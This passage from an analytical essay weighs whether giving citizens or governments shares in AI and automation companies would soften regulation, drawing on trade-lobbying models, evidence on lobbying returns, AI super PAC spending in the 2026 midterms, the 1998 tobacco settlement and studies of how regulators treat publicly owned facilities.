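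The model leads to a formula for the tariff on each industry's product. In the notation of MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.581 International Trade* (2013), it is:

t / (1 + t) = [(I − α) / (a + α)] × (z / e)

- t is the tariff rate, so 0.1 means 10%.
- I is 1 if the industry's owners have organised a lobby and 0 if they haven't.
- α is the fraction of the population that belongs to any organised group of owners.
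- a is the weight that the policymaker gives to general welfare relative to contributions.
- z is the industry's domestic output divided by imports of the same product. A large industry has more to gain from a tariff, and a tariff does less damage when imports are small.
- e measures how sharply imports fall when their price rises. Governments protect an industry less when e is high, because the tariff then does more harm to the economy.

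An organised industry gets a positive tariff as long as α is below 1, and the tariff shrinks as α rises. When every industry has a lobby and every citizen belongs to one, I and α both equal 1, so the numerator is zero and no industry gets protection.

For example, in a country where everyone is either a shoemaker or a weaver and both trades have lobbies, the shoemakers would pay for a tariff on shoes, but the weavers, who have to buy shoes, would pay to stop it. The tariff makes the country as a whole poorer, so it costs the weavers more than the shoemakers gain, and the weavers can outbid them. The shoemakers can block a tariff on cloth in the same way. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in an empirical test also titled *Protection for Sale*, note that when everyone has a lobby, the joint interests of all the lobbies are the same as society's. An industry can profit from a tariff only at the expense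 of people who have no lobby.

Lenient regulation of an automation company resembles a tariff in that the owners keep the extra profit and other people suffer the harm. If every adult owns an equal part of the company, the owners and the people harmed are the same group, and as a group they want to block only rules that cost more than they are worth. The voting condition likewise implies that if the public owns the whole company in equal shares and everyone suffers equal harm, citizens oppose a rule exactly when L is greater than H. In Mayer's model, too, a voter who owns exactly an average share of an industry wants no tariff.

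So a company that turns the whole public into owners may create a fairly impartial judge of its own regulation. This can still protect the company against wasteful rules, but only if the public owns a lot of it. Consider a rule that costs the company $20 billion but prevents only $10 billion of harm, spread equally across all adults. Without a stake, every adult would save $40 and support the rule. If the public owned the whole company, every adult would also lose $80, and no one would support it. If the public owned only 5%, each adult would lose just $4 and still support the rule.

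Goldberg and Maggi tested the formula on American non-tariff barriers from 1983, such as quotas and anti-dumping duties. The pattern of protection across industries broadly fit the model. To their surprise, they also found that the government gave general welfare a weight of about 0.98 and contributions about 0.02. Helpman reports that they estimated that roughly 85% of the population belonged to organised groups. If a is 50 and z equals e, the formula gives an organised industry a tariff of about 1.8% when a tenth of the population belongs to a lobby, and about 0.3% when 85% does.

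Goldberg and Maggi made a judgement call in counting an industry as organised if its political contributions were large enough, and the 85% is an estimate from the model rather than a count of members. It also seems far too high if it means people who actively lobby. In the model, citizens are represented as soon as the owners in their industry have a lobby, and the collective-action problem never arises within the group. Real citizens with a small dividend might have no lobby representing them, and then the dividend would not raise α.

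### Harm and ownership rarely go together

Defenders of the stakeholding strategy can reply that the objection assumes everyone suffers alike. In Grossman and Helpman's model, all citizens have the same tastes and pay the same higher prices when the government imposes a tariff. Automation, by contrast, may take away most of a translator's income while a retired teacher notices only cheaper services, and a public wealth fund would pay them both the same dividend. The teacher then has something to lose from a rule and little to gain, like the 150 million adults in the example. A sale of shares would widen the gap, because people who have lost their jobs to automation can rarely afford to buy stock.

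This is a good reply for elections, because each person has one vote however much they stand to gain or lose. Unequal harm gives the company a majority of votes, but it doesn't change the total at stake on either side, so the reply is much weaker when influence depends on money. In the example, the rule is worth $39.6 billion to the 100 million people it protects, after subtracting their lost dividends. The other 150 million lose only $600 million between them, and the company's private owners lose $19 billion. If everyone were organised and could pay for influence, the rule's supporters could offer about twice as much as its opponents.

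A hundred million people scattered across many occupations would struggle to organise, so the company might still outspend them. But it would then have won through its own lobbying and their difficulty organising, with very little help from the stake. The stakeholding strategy is therefore most promising when a rule goes to a referendum or dominates an election.

A stake that once produced a majority against regulation could also stop doing so if automation spreads from a few occupations to most of them, because fewer citizens would be unharmed. The company would need to increase the stake as its products displaced more people, which it may be able to afford if its profits rise at the same time.

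### What shareholders have to notice

Citizens with a stake will defend the company only if they keep their shares until the vote, pay attention to policy, and understand how a rule would affect what they receive. The voters in Biais and Perotti's model do all three. Unlike most real voters, they also face a single question, redistribution, on which the two parties clearly differ.

Grossman and Helpman relaxed the assumption about attention in a later model, from 1996. Some of their voters are knowledgeable and choose the party whose policies are best for them. Others are impressionable, and campaign spending sways them. Parties want votes from both, so they balance good policies against the contributions that pay for advertising. Helpman's lecture gives the weight they put on welfare relative to contributions as:

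a = σf / [(1 − σ)h]

σ is the fraction of voters who are knowledgeable, f measures how readily those voters change sides over policy, and h measures how effectively money wins over the rest. If the knowledgeable fraction falls from a half to a fifth, with nothing else changing, a falls by three quarters.

A stake can directly change someone's vote only if they know that a rule threatens it. Somebody who never thinks about their $4 stake is one of the impressionable voters, who respond to whichever side has the better advertisements. Giving out stakes therefore works best among voters who already follow policy closely, and among the rest it may only give the company a better message to advertise.

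The company could tell its shareholders which candidate would protect their income. Grossman and Helpman studied such endorsements and found that they have no effect on the result when a dispute is purely about who gets the money, because everyone outside the group also sees the endorsement and concludes that the candidate is bad for them. An endorsement can help when the issue involves more than dividing a fixed sum, because the candidate may gain more votes inside the group than they lose outside it. An automation company that endorsed a candidate would also reveal its preference to workers who fear losing their jobs to its products.

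People can most easily see how a rule affects their payout when they own publicly traded shares. Deutsche Telekom's investors could look up what the minister's announcement had cost them long before it affected a dividend. The effect is harder to see in a diversified public fund. Suppose a rule reduces the value of AI companies by $20 billion, and Sanders's fund owns half of their stock. The fund loses $10 billion, and a 5% annual dividend falls by $500 million, or about $1.50 per person. An ordinary 1% movement in the value of a $7 trillion fund would change the same dividend by about $10 per person, so even a citizen who checked every payment couldn't tell that the rule had made a difference. The effect would be much easier to notice if the payment came directly from one company and carried its name.

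## The case for paying lobbyists instead

A company that hires lobbyists has to persuade a few dozen legislators and officials whose job is to keep track of policy. It doesn't need millions of people to notice that a rule has cost them $1.50. On a committee of 25 members, 13 votes can change a bill. Most members will already have made up their minds, so the company can concentrate on the three or four who haven't.

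Lobbyists can also work on technical details that voters never see. Suppose a bill would require a person to review every decision that an automation company's software makes about a customer. That could wipe out the savings from automation, whereas a rule covering only "significant" decisions might cost very little. A lobbyist can ask legislators to add that word. Citizens with a stake can only support or oppose the whole bill, and few of them will read it. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two AI companies told Congress in the second quarter of 2026 that they had lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, which rarely decide how people vote.

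Lobbying is also more flexible than giving citizens a stake. A company can hire a lobbying firm soon after a bill appears, move it to another bill the next month and cancel the contract when the threat has passed. A stake takes much longer to set up, and withdrawing it would anger the people who receive it.

### How lobbyists get results

Lobbying starts with access, which means getting a legislator or official to listen. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills introduced in the current Congress. Nobody in Congress can study them all, so information is valuable. A lobbyist can bring an analysis of a bill, a draft amendment and a list of colleagues who might support it, which may save a legislator's staff weeks of work. The lobbyist doesn't have to change anyone's mind, because this help lets legislators who already agree with the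 company do more.

*The Market for Political Influence* summarises research showing that former officials earn a substantial premium as lobbyists, but lose it when the politicians they know leave office. Clients therefore seem to pay mostly for contacts, since expertise would outlast an election. Companies need to replace those contacts regularly as power changes hands. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026), so a lobbyist whose contacts are all Republicans is probably worth less than before.

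Campaign money may help a company get legislators to listen. American companies can't give their own money to candidates for Congress, but their employees can contribute through the company's political action committee, or PAC. A super PAC can spend without limit on elections but can't give to candidates. Its spending can help an ally, and the prospect of millions of dollars of advertising against them can frighten other legislators.

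### What a dollar of lobbying returns

The best-known estimate of the return on lobbying is more than $220 for every $1 spent, or 22,000%. It comes from *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, 2009), which studied the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004. The act gave multinational companies one year to bring foreign earnings home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of the usual 35%. The paper used audited tax disclosures to compare what companies saved with what they had spent on lobbying for the provision. According to a newspaper report quoted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009), 93 large companies spent $283 million and saved over $62 billion in total. The Christian Science Monitor (2009) reported that the drugmaker Eli Lilly spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion.

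Another dollar of lobbying would probably not have earned another $220. The calculation attributes the whole tax break to lobbying, although Congress might have passed something similar without it. It also covers only one campaign, which succeeded. A company that fought for ten such provisions and won one would have a much lower return overall. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knew whether the figure was typical, because researchers can rarely estimate the direct benefit of lobbying.

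But the 93 companies' lobbying only had to raise the provision's chance of passing by half a percentage point to be worthwhile. That would have made their expected gain $310 million, slightly more than they spent.

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, directly estimated how lobbying affects a law's chances of passing. She collected data on all federal energy legislation in the 110th Congress (2007 to 2009) and the energy sector's lobbying, then built a model in which companies choose how much to spend to make a policy more or less likely to pass. Their spending had a statistically significant but very small effect, a 0.05 percent greater chance that a policy becomes law, according to a summary published by LSE. The average return on lobbying spending was still over 130%.

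These two results can both be true because the policies are worth so much. Suppose a company would gain $10 billion from a policy, and spending $2.2 million on lobbying raises the policy's chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points. The expected gain is $5 million, an expected return of about 130%, even though the lobbying usually won't change whether the policy passes.

Kang's estimate leaves out some of what lobbyists do. She notes that they may influence which policies Congress discusses, and that their mere presence in Washington may keep some proposals off the agenda. Her data don't include rules that no legislator proposed, though preventing such a rule may be the company's biggest success.

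An automation company would mostly lobby to block legislation, and some evidence suggests this is easier than passing it. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes research on a major American climate bill from 2009. Lobbying was significantly more effective when it came from firms that expected to lose money from the bill. That is only one bill, but a company facing a ban or a special tax would be in much the same position as those firms.

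Investors also seem to think lobbying is worth something. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms* examined the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act, which restricted what lobbyists could do and raised the penalties for violations. Shares of the companies that lobbied most did 0.7% worse than expected over three days and 1.4% worse over 21 days. The three-day figure is more convincing because other news had less time to affect prices.

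### Why the return is hard to measure

Companies choose when to lobby and whom to support, which can make lobbying look much more or much less effective than it is. Suppose a company ignores bills that have a 10% chance of passing and lobbies against bills that have an 80% chance, reducing that chance to 70%. The bills it opposes will still pass seven times as often as the bills it ignores. Anyone who compared the two groups would conclude that lobbying against a bill makes it more likely to pass.

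Campaign money usually looks more effective than it is, because donors like to back likely winners. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, said that its side had won 86 of the 93 races it spent money on in 2026, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's side had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million had gone to candidates who lost.

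Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch avoided this problem in research they summarised for the Cato Institute by studying very close elections in which a listed company had given money to only one candidate. Luck largely decides such elections, so companies whose candidates barely win should otherwise resemble those whose candidates barely lose. If contributions buy favours, shares in the companies that backed winners should do better after the election. Across nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 firms over more than three decades, they found essentially no difference. They got almost the same result when they used betting markets to track candidates' chances during uncertain Senate races.

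The study could rule out a company gaining more than 0.3% of its value from having one more politician it had funded in office. That limit is tight for an ordinary company, but at OpenAI's July valuation of about $850 billion, 0.3% would be roughly $2.6 billion, which would easily justify any contribution the company's PAC could make. Fowler and his co-authors accept that small contributions may still be worthwhile for large firms. Their result is mainly evidence against the idea that companies can routinely buy very valuable favours this way.

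### Why companies spend so little

If political spending usually paid as well as the 2004 tax break suggests, companies should spend far more on it. An investor who earns 22,000% would normally keep adding money until the return fell to an ordinary level. In the early 1970s Gordon Tullock, a founder of public choice, asked why there was so little money in American politics when the policies at stake were worth so much, a question economists call Tullock's puzzle.

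*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) argues that most campaign contributions aren't an attempt to buy policy. Individuals give most of the money, and they give more as their incomes rise, as they might with a hobby. It also found that contributions had not grown appreciably as a share of the economy in over 100 years, and had probably shrunk.

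Ansolabehere and colleagues also reviewed earlier research and found that only one in four studies supported the popular belief that contributions buy legislators' votes. The apparent link between money and votes mostly disappeared when they allowed for lasting differences between legislators and between their constituencies. A senator from a farming state, for example, will probably vote for farm subsidies with or without the farm lobby's money. They concluded that the real puzzle is why organised interests give anything.

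This answer is quite persuasive about somebody who gives $50 to a favourite candidate, but less so about a technology investor who gives $25 million to a super PAC, a kind of committee that didn't exist when that answer was written. It also concerns contributions, while the estimates by Alexander and Kang concern lobbying.

Diminishing returns may explain more of the puzzle for lobbying. A company's first lobbyist gets it a meeting with an important committee chair, but the twentieth may add almost nothing, so the average return can be very high even though the next dollar earns little. Lobbying would then be a cheap defence, but a company with $1 billion to spend on politics would struggle to find useful work for all the lobbyists it could hire.

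### What AI companies spend in Washington

AI companies' lobbying budgets look tiny beside the decisions they hope to influence. These are the latest individual totals for federal lobbying:

| Company | Spending | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | July to September |
| Google | About $6.5 million | January to June |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | April to June |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | April to June |
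| OpenAI | $1.2 million | April to June |

Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) gives the figure for Meta. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, gives the one for Google. The other three figures come from Stan.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September, according to POGO, an American watchdog group. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the previous quarter, while the table's figures for the three companies add up to $4.4 million. The two counts probably include different filings, but both show rapid growth.

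Google's and Microsoft's lobbying spending has stayed roughly level, as Digi.no reported, while Anthropic's nearly tripled in the first half of the year and OpenAI's nearly doubled. Lobbyists and political experts attributed the increase to a growing number of political fights, and said the industry was building a more permanent presence in Washington. These totals don't include lobbying of state governments, advertising or election spending. Bombardini and Trebbi count "dark money", political spending by groups that don't have to reveal their donors, among the more opaque channels of corporate influence.

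### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to figures Sataua (2026) cites in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. Most of the money came from two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

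The networks' biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan noted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Leading the Future kept one opponent out of Congress but didn't gain a clear ally. Its spending may still have discouraged other state legislators from writing similar bills, an effect that election results wouldn't show.

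The networks then became much more cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, and that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent, out of the roughly $100 million it started with.

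Pro-AI groups spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina than on any other competitive race, and their candidate lost. They put about $4.8 million behind the Republican, Darline Graham, by Sataua's count. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. The money may have hurt Graham by giving Andrews a line of attack. White also found that candidates backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided.

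Candidates with AI money might have lost without it, though, because it was a bad year for Republicans in general. Pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) calculates that only 44% of the $3.2 billion that outside groups of all kinds spent on the general election backed winners. The biggest spender, a Republican super PAC, spent 3% of its $345 million on winners. Wealthy donors also didn't lose everywhere, as a proposed wealth tax in California was trailing the day after the election (Gioino, 2026, *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’*).

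According to Stan, Sam Altman concluded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may be right about elections. More than 75% of Americans were worried about the growth of AI in a September poll that Rouhandeh cites, and seven in ten opposed data centres in their communities. When voters care about an issue and dislike the industry involved, a politician who sides with the industry risks losing more support than its advertising can easily win back. Olson expected business to lose its usual advantage on national questions of this kind.

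An industry's rivals can spend too. Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one in the Bores race, and both used money from people who build or invest in AI. A divided industry may spend heavily on campaigns that offset each other. Super PACs also get much of their power from fear, as White argues about Fairshake, so an expensive defeat makes their next threat less frightening.

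None of this is strong evidence about quiet lobbying on details. In September, when the public was already hostile, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that AI companies, not Congress, were responsible for making AI safe (Saunders, *AIPolitics 29*, 2026). Johnson, whose party has since lost its majority, opposed a moratorium on AI development and warned about competition from China, so he may have reached that view without help from lobbyists.

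### When a company asks for regulation

Anthropic has asked for more regulation, whereas the case for lobbying so far has assumed that companies want less. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called in an essay for AI companies to slow down, though he opposes a general pause. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that would require companies building the most advanced models to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

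David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that Amodei's proposals had met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

Stigler's theory partly supports Sacks, since safety rules can keep out new competitors. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would hardly notice, but a startup with $100 million in funding might give up. In October Sacks had complained more specifically about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft covered any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed threshold like this. Sacks predicted that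 the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

Anthropic also had commercial reasons to like a slower race. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning at the time of Amodei's September essay and was preparing to sell shares. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the real motive might be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money. A rule that slows everyone would let both companies save money without falling behind each other.

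On the other hand, the plan would restrict Anthropic at least as much as most of its competitors. A company that only wanted to keep out startups would have little reason to invite government evaluators into its laboratory, or to give officials the power to stop its training runs. The waiting period would apply first to whichever company had the strongest model, and in November that was Anthropic. The rules would also do little to protect it from OpenAI, Google or Meta, which can all afford to comply.

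In September Sacks raised a different objection. Saunders quotes him telling Amodei to go ahead and slow down and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". But a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to competitors. A law that binds every company is a standard solution to this collective-action problem. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break antitrust law, and Saunders notes that the AI companies had asked Congress for a bill on antitrust.

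A rule can make AI safer and also help Anthropic. Anthropic's motives wouldn't settle whether a rule is regulatory capture, because capture requires an outcome against the public interest. A sincere proposal could still harm the public if it shut out useful competitors for little gain in safety, and a selfish one could be good policy. Sacks wrote in October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to companies at the true frontier. Much of the dispute therefore depends on where Congress sets the threshold, and lobbyists are good at changing technical details like this.

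## Would a government that owns shares regulate less or more?

Most of the AI proposals would put the public's shares in a fund, so the state that regulates the companies would also collect part of their profits. Critics expect such a state to regulate the companies less strictly. Advocates of public ownership think the state could restrain the companies better, because it could vote its shares and put directors on their boards.

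The American government already has a financial interest in company profits, because the federal corporate tax takes 21% of them. If a safety rule cut AI companies' taxable profits by $10 billion a year, the Treasury would lose $2.1 billion in tax at the full rate. A 5% public stake would add about $0.4 billion to the public's loss, and a 50% stake about $4 billion. A stake as small as the one OpenAI has discussed would matter much less than the existing tax, at least for a profitable company. But a company that loses money pays no tax, and its shares can still be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A government that owns some of those shares has a reason to protect the company long before it earns a profit.

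### The case that the state would go easy

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's aims but prefer other methods. They argue that ownership would give the government reasons to remove regulations, allow companies to exploit workers and users, suppress competition and promote AI where it isn't appropriate. If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion, the value of the fund's stake would double too, and they expect the fund's managers to support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They also think AI billionaires are open to the idea because the billionaires expect to gain more from favourable policy than they lose in stock.

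Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, warned that the government might avoid imposing or enforcing safety rules that would reduce the value of its own shares. The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI* connects the warning to an executive order that Trump signed three days before he spoke about sharing AI profits. In the order, he asked companies to submit their most advanced models for government testing before release, but did not require it. A government with shares would have one more reason to keep the tests voluntary. But the government made them voluntary when it owned no part of OpenAI or Anthropic, so a lenient policy under public ownership wouldn't prove that ownership had caused it.

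Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Gans (2026), in *Equity as Tribute*, shows that shares given to a government could equally be protection money. Suppose a company is worth $120 billion under mild rules and $100 billion under strict ones, and that a 10% stake would persuade the government to choose mild rules. If the government was otherwise going to be strict, the owners gain by donating the stake, because they keep $108 billion instead of $100 billion. But the government might have threatened strict rules only to get the shares. The owners would still agree, but they would be $12 billion worse off than if it had left them alone. An outsider would see a willing donation in both cases and couldn't tell from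 it whether the owners had benefited.

Gans accepts that government stakes can sometimes be useful. Politicians may care too little about shareholders and so regulate too harshly, and a small non-voting stake can correct this. Critics of public ownership tend not to consider that softer regulation is an improvement in this case.

### The case for votes and board seats

Wilkins and Tucker (2026) point out in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that voters can't elect OpenAI's board, or decide whether a model should put accuracy before keeping users engaged, or whether the next data centres will run on gas or wind. A public director could raise these questions inside the company and vote on them. Wilkins and Tucker also think shareholders can act faster than regulators. Within months of acquiring partial control over US Steel, the Trump administration made the company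 reopen a plant in Granite City, Illinois.

That example shows that a government can direct a company it partly owns. But reopening a steel plant creates jobs and pleases voters, so politicians had plenty of reason to do it. It would be harder for a government to use its shareholder vote to delay a profitable AI model, because the delay would cost the fund money and might not please any voters. Wilkins and Tucker regard the money as a fairly small part of the reason to own shares, and expect dividends of tens of billions of dollars a year at most. If they are right, the conflict of interest would be small too. Bernie Sanders's office has promised payments of over $1,000 a person, and a government that had to deliver those would be much more reluctant to vote for a delay.

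Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, also want the public to have "a voice inside" the largest AI companies. Sanders turned the two law professors' proposed tax, payable in shares, into his bill. They argue that public directors could block decisions that harm Americans and push for ones that help them. With half the seats, public directors could block a decision but would need at least one private director's support to pass one. A board also governs only its own company, so unlike a regulation, it can't stop a competitor from releasing a product it has rejected.

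David Sacks objects to this kind of control. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) quotes him warning that public ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that has already begun. He fears that officials would use the companies' models to watch citizens, enforce political conformity and rewrite history, probably at conservatives' expense. He isn't worried that the state would regulate AI companies too gently. Wilkins and Tucker, on the left, share some of his fear of government control, since they concede that a Trump government might use board seats to enrich the president's family.

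### Why the terms of the stake matter

A non-voting stake would ease some of Sacks's fears, because officials couldn't use it to direct the company. It would also give the state a reason to regulate leniently, without adding to its power to regulate strictly. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect a voluntary deal between Trump and Altman to produce a non-voting stake. They call such a deal "another form of corruption", in which AI companies bribe Trump to stall regulation.

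They prefer a compulsory transfer, since a company that has to give up its shares can't ask for anything in return. They also argue that a tax set by law would protect companies from arbitrary demands, such as the administration's recent order that made Anthropic take its Fable model offline. But although a tax would remove the bargain, the state would still have a financial interest in the share price, however it got the shares. Sanders's tax would also leave the state with ten times as much to lose as OpenAI's 5% offer would.

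A government's incentives, like a citizen's, depend on what else its fund owns. The fund Altman has discussed, which Digi.no's *FT* (2026) described, would give a government a reason to favour the whole industry, but not to favour OpenAI over its American rivals. An index fund, which owns a little of almost every listed company, would give it a stake in other industries too. Suppose a rule on cybersecurity costs AI companies $20 billion and saves other listed companies $15 billion in damage from hackers. A fund that owns half of the AI companies and nothing else loses $10 billion. A fund that owns 1% of every listed company loses only $50 million, and would gain if the rule prevented more than $20 billion in damage to the other companies. Neither fund's gains or losses would include harm to people outside the stock market, such as a translator's lost wages.

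### The tobacco settlement

American states have received money from an industry they wanted to restrain. In 1998, 46 of them settled claims against the tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers. The companies agreed to pay the states every year in perpetuity, an estimated $206 billion by 2025, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. The states got this income without shares or votes, so their position was much like that of a fund with a non-voting stake.

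In March 2003, Judge Nicholas Byron of Madison County, Illinois, ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion in *Price v. Philip Morris*. About 1.1 million smokers had accused the company of misleading them about the safety of "light" cigarettes. A company that appeals normally has to post an appeal bond, which guarantees that the winners will be paid if the appeal fails. Illinois required the bond to cover the judgment, interest and costs, and Byron set it at $12 billion.

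Philip Morris wrote to the states' attorneys general that it was "presently uncertain" whether it could also make its next settlement payment, about $2.6 billion due on 15 April. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids called this a threat in *Philip Morris Threatens to Cut Off State Settlement Payments* (2003). Some attorneys general threatened to sue the company. But 37 attorneys general also filed a brief asking Byron to set a bond low enough to protect the payments and high enough to protect the smokers.

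They insisted that they were defending the states and their citizens, not Philip Morris. According to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, Christine Gregoire, the state's attorney general, said that the states would dispute only the size of the bond and that the company should pay the judgment if it finally lost. The states did need the money. Oklahoma's attorney general, Drew Edmondson, said that many had already written it into their budgets, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Judge asked to lower tobacco bond in Illinois lawsuit*.

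Thirteen states didn't join the brief. One was California, although it would have lost $330.7 million, more than any other state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*. Maine also stayed out, and a Bangor Daily News editorial praised that decision because the brief took Philip Morris at its word, even though the company's parent had earned more than $11 billion the year before.

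On 14 April, Byron reduced the bond to $6.8 billion, and Philip Morris said it would pay the states on time. Los Angeles Times' *Judge Slashes Philip Morris’ Appeal Bond* reported that the smokers' lawyer attributed the cut to "incredible pressure" on the judge. Byron restored the $12 billion bond in August after an appeals court ruling, but the Illinois Supreme Court lowered it again in September, according to KFF Health News' *Illinois Supreme Court Lowers Philip Morris USA Appeal Bond*. The same court threw out the judgment against Philip Morris in 2005, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Price v. Philip Morris, Inc* (2005), so the smaller bond didn't cost the smokers any money.

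Some states went further and changed their laws. New Jersey capped appeal bonds for companies in the settlement at $50 million, less than half of one per cent of the Illinois award. New Jersey Legislature's *Section 52:4D-13* (2019) gives the reason that a tobacco bankruptcy could interrupt the payments and "would hurt the residents of New Jersey". California, which had stayed out of the brief, has a cap of $150 million "to secure and protect the moneys" from the settlement, according to CDTFA's *Section 104558* (2024). South Carolina excused companies in the settlement from posting any bond, according to ATRA's *Appeal Bond Reform*, a list kept by a group that campaigns for such limits.

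The caps also had a respectable justification. Rendleman (2006), in *A Cap on the Defendant's Appeal Bond?*, points out that a company that can't afford the bond may never get to challenge an enormous award, and higher courts overturned both of the largest awards to smokers. But he would have capped only the part of the bond that covers punitive damages. A legislature that cared only about fair appeals would have had no reason to limit the protection to companies that were paying the state.

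The tobacco case therefore supports the critics on the fairly narrow point that the states helped to keep Philip Morris solvent. They didn't defend smoking itself, and Gregoire reported that Washington's prevention programmes had helped to cut smoking among 12th graders by 36%. But *Maximizing Public Benefit From Opioid Settlement Resources* (Pack, Healton and Galea, 2020) reports that by 2018 the states had used only 2.6% of their settlement and tobacco tax money to prevent or reduce harm from tobacco. Federal regulators, whose government wasn't a party to the settlement, banned words such as "light" from cigarette labels in 2010, according to Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court Voids $10.1B Philip Morris 'Light' Verdict* (2015).

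States that had borrowed against the payments were especially exposed. After the Illinois verdict, rating firms downgraded $18 billion of state bonds that depended on future tobacco money, and California postponed a $2.3 billion sale. Bearer-Friend and Polcz list support for government borrowing as an advantage of a public AI fund. The tobacco bonds suggest that such borrowing would worsen the conflict of interest, because lenders would react to a threatening lawsuit or regulation long before the fund's dividends fell.

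### How regulators treat public facilities

A state has an even closer relationship with a facility it owns outright. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities that do the same work under the same American laws. It covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities. The comparison allows for differences such as facility size, water source, local incomes and state.

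| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air pollution rules | 9% more common | Yes |
| Serious or persistent breach of air pollution rules | 20% more common | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Testing and reporting violations at water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for breaking air pollution rules | 1% less likely | No |
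| A fine for breaking air pollution rules | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action against a water utility | 3% less likely | No |

Only about 5% of power plants and hospitals were in serious breach in a given year, so an increase of 20% is about one percentage point. The evidence that public facilities break the rules more often is quite strong for these types of facility, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of large polluter. The evidence that regulators punish public facilities less depends mainly on the fines.

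Konisky and Teodoro's explanation is mainly political and has little to do with profit. The manager of a public utility needs politicians to approve higher water bills before it can buy better equipment, so obeying the rules is politically difficult. Regulators also have less leverage, because a fine falls on the public they serve and they can't realistically close the only water supplier in town. A partly public AI company, by contrast, could raise money from investors, and regulators could restrict it without cutting off anyone's water.

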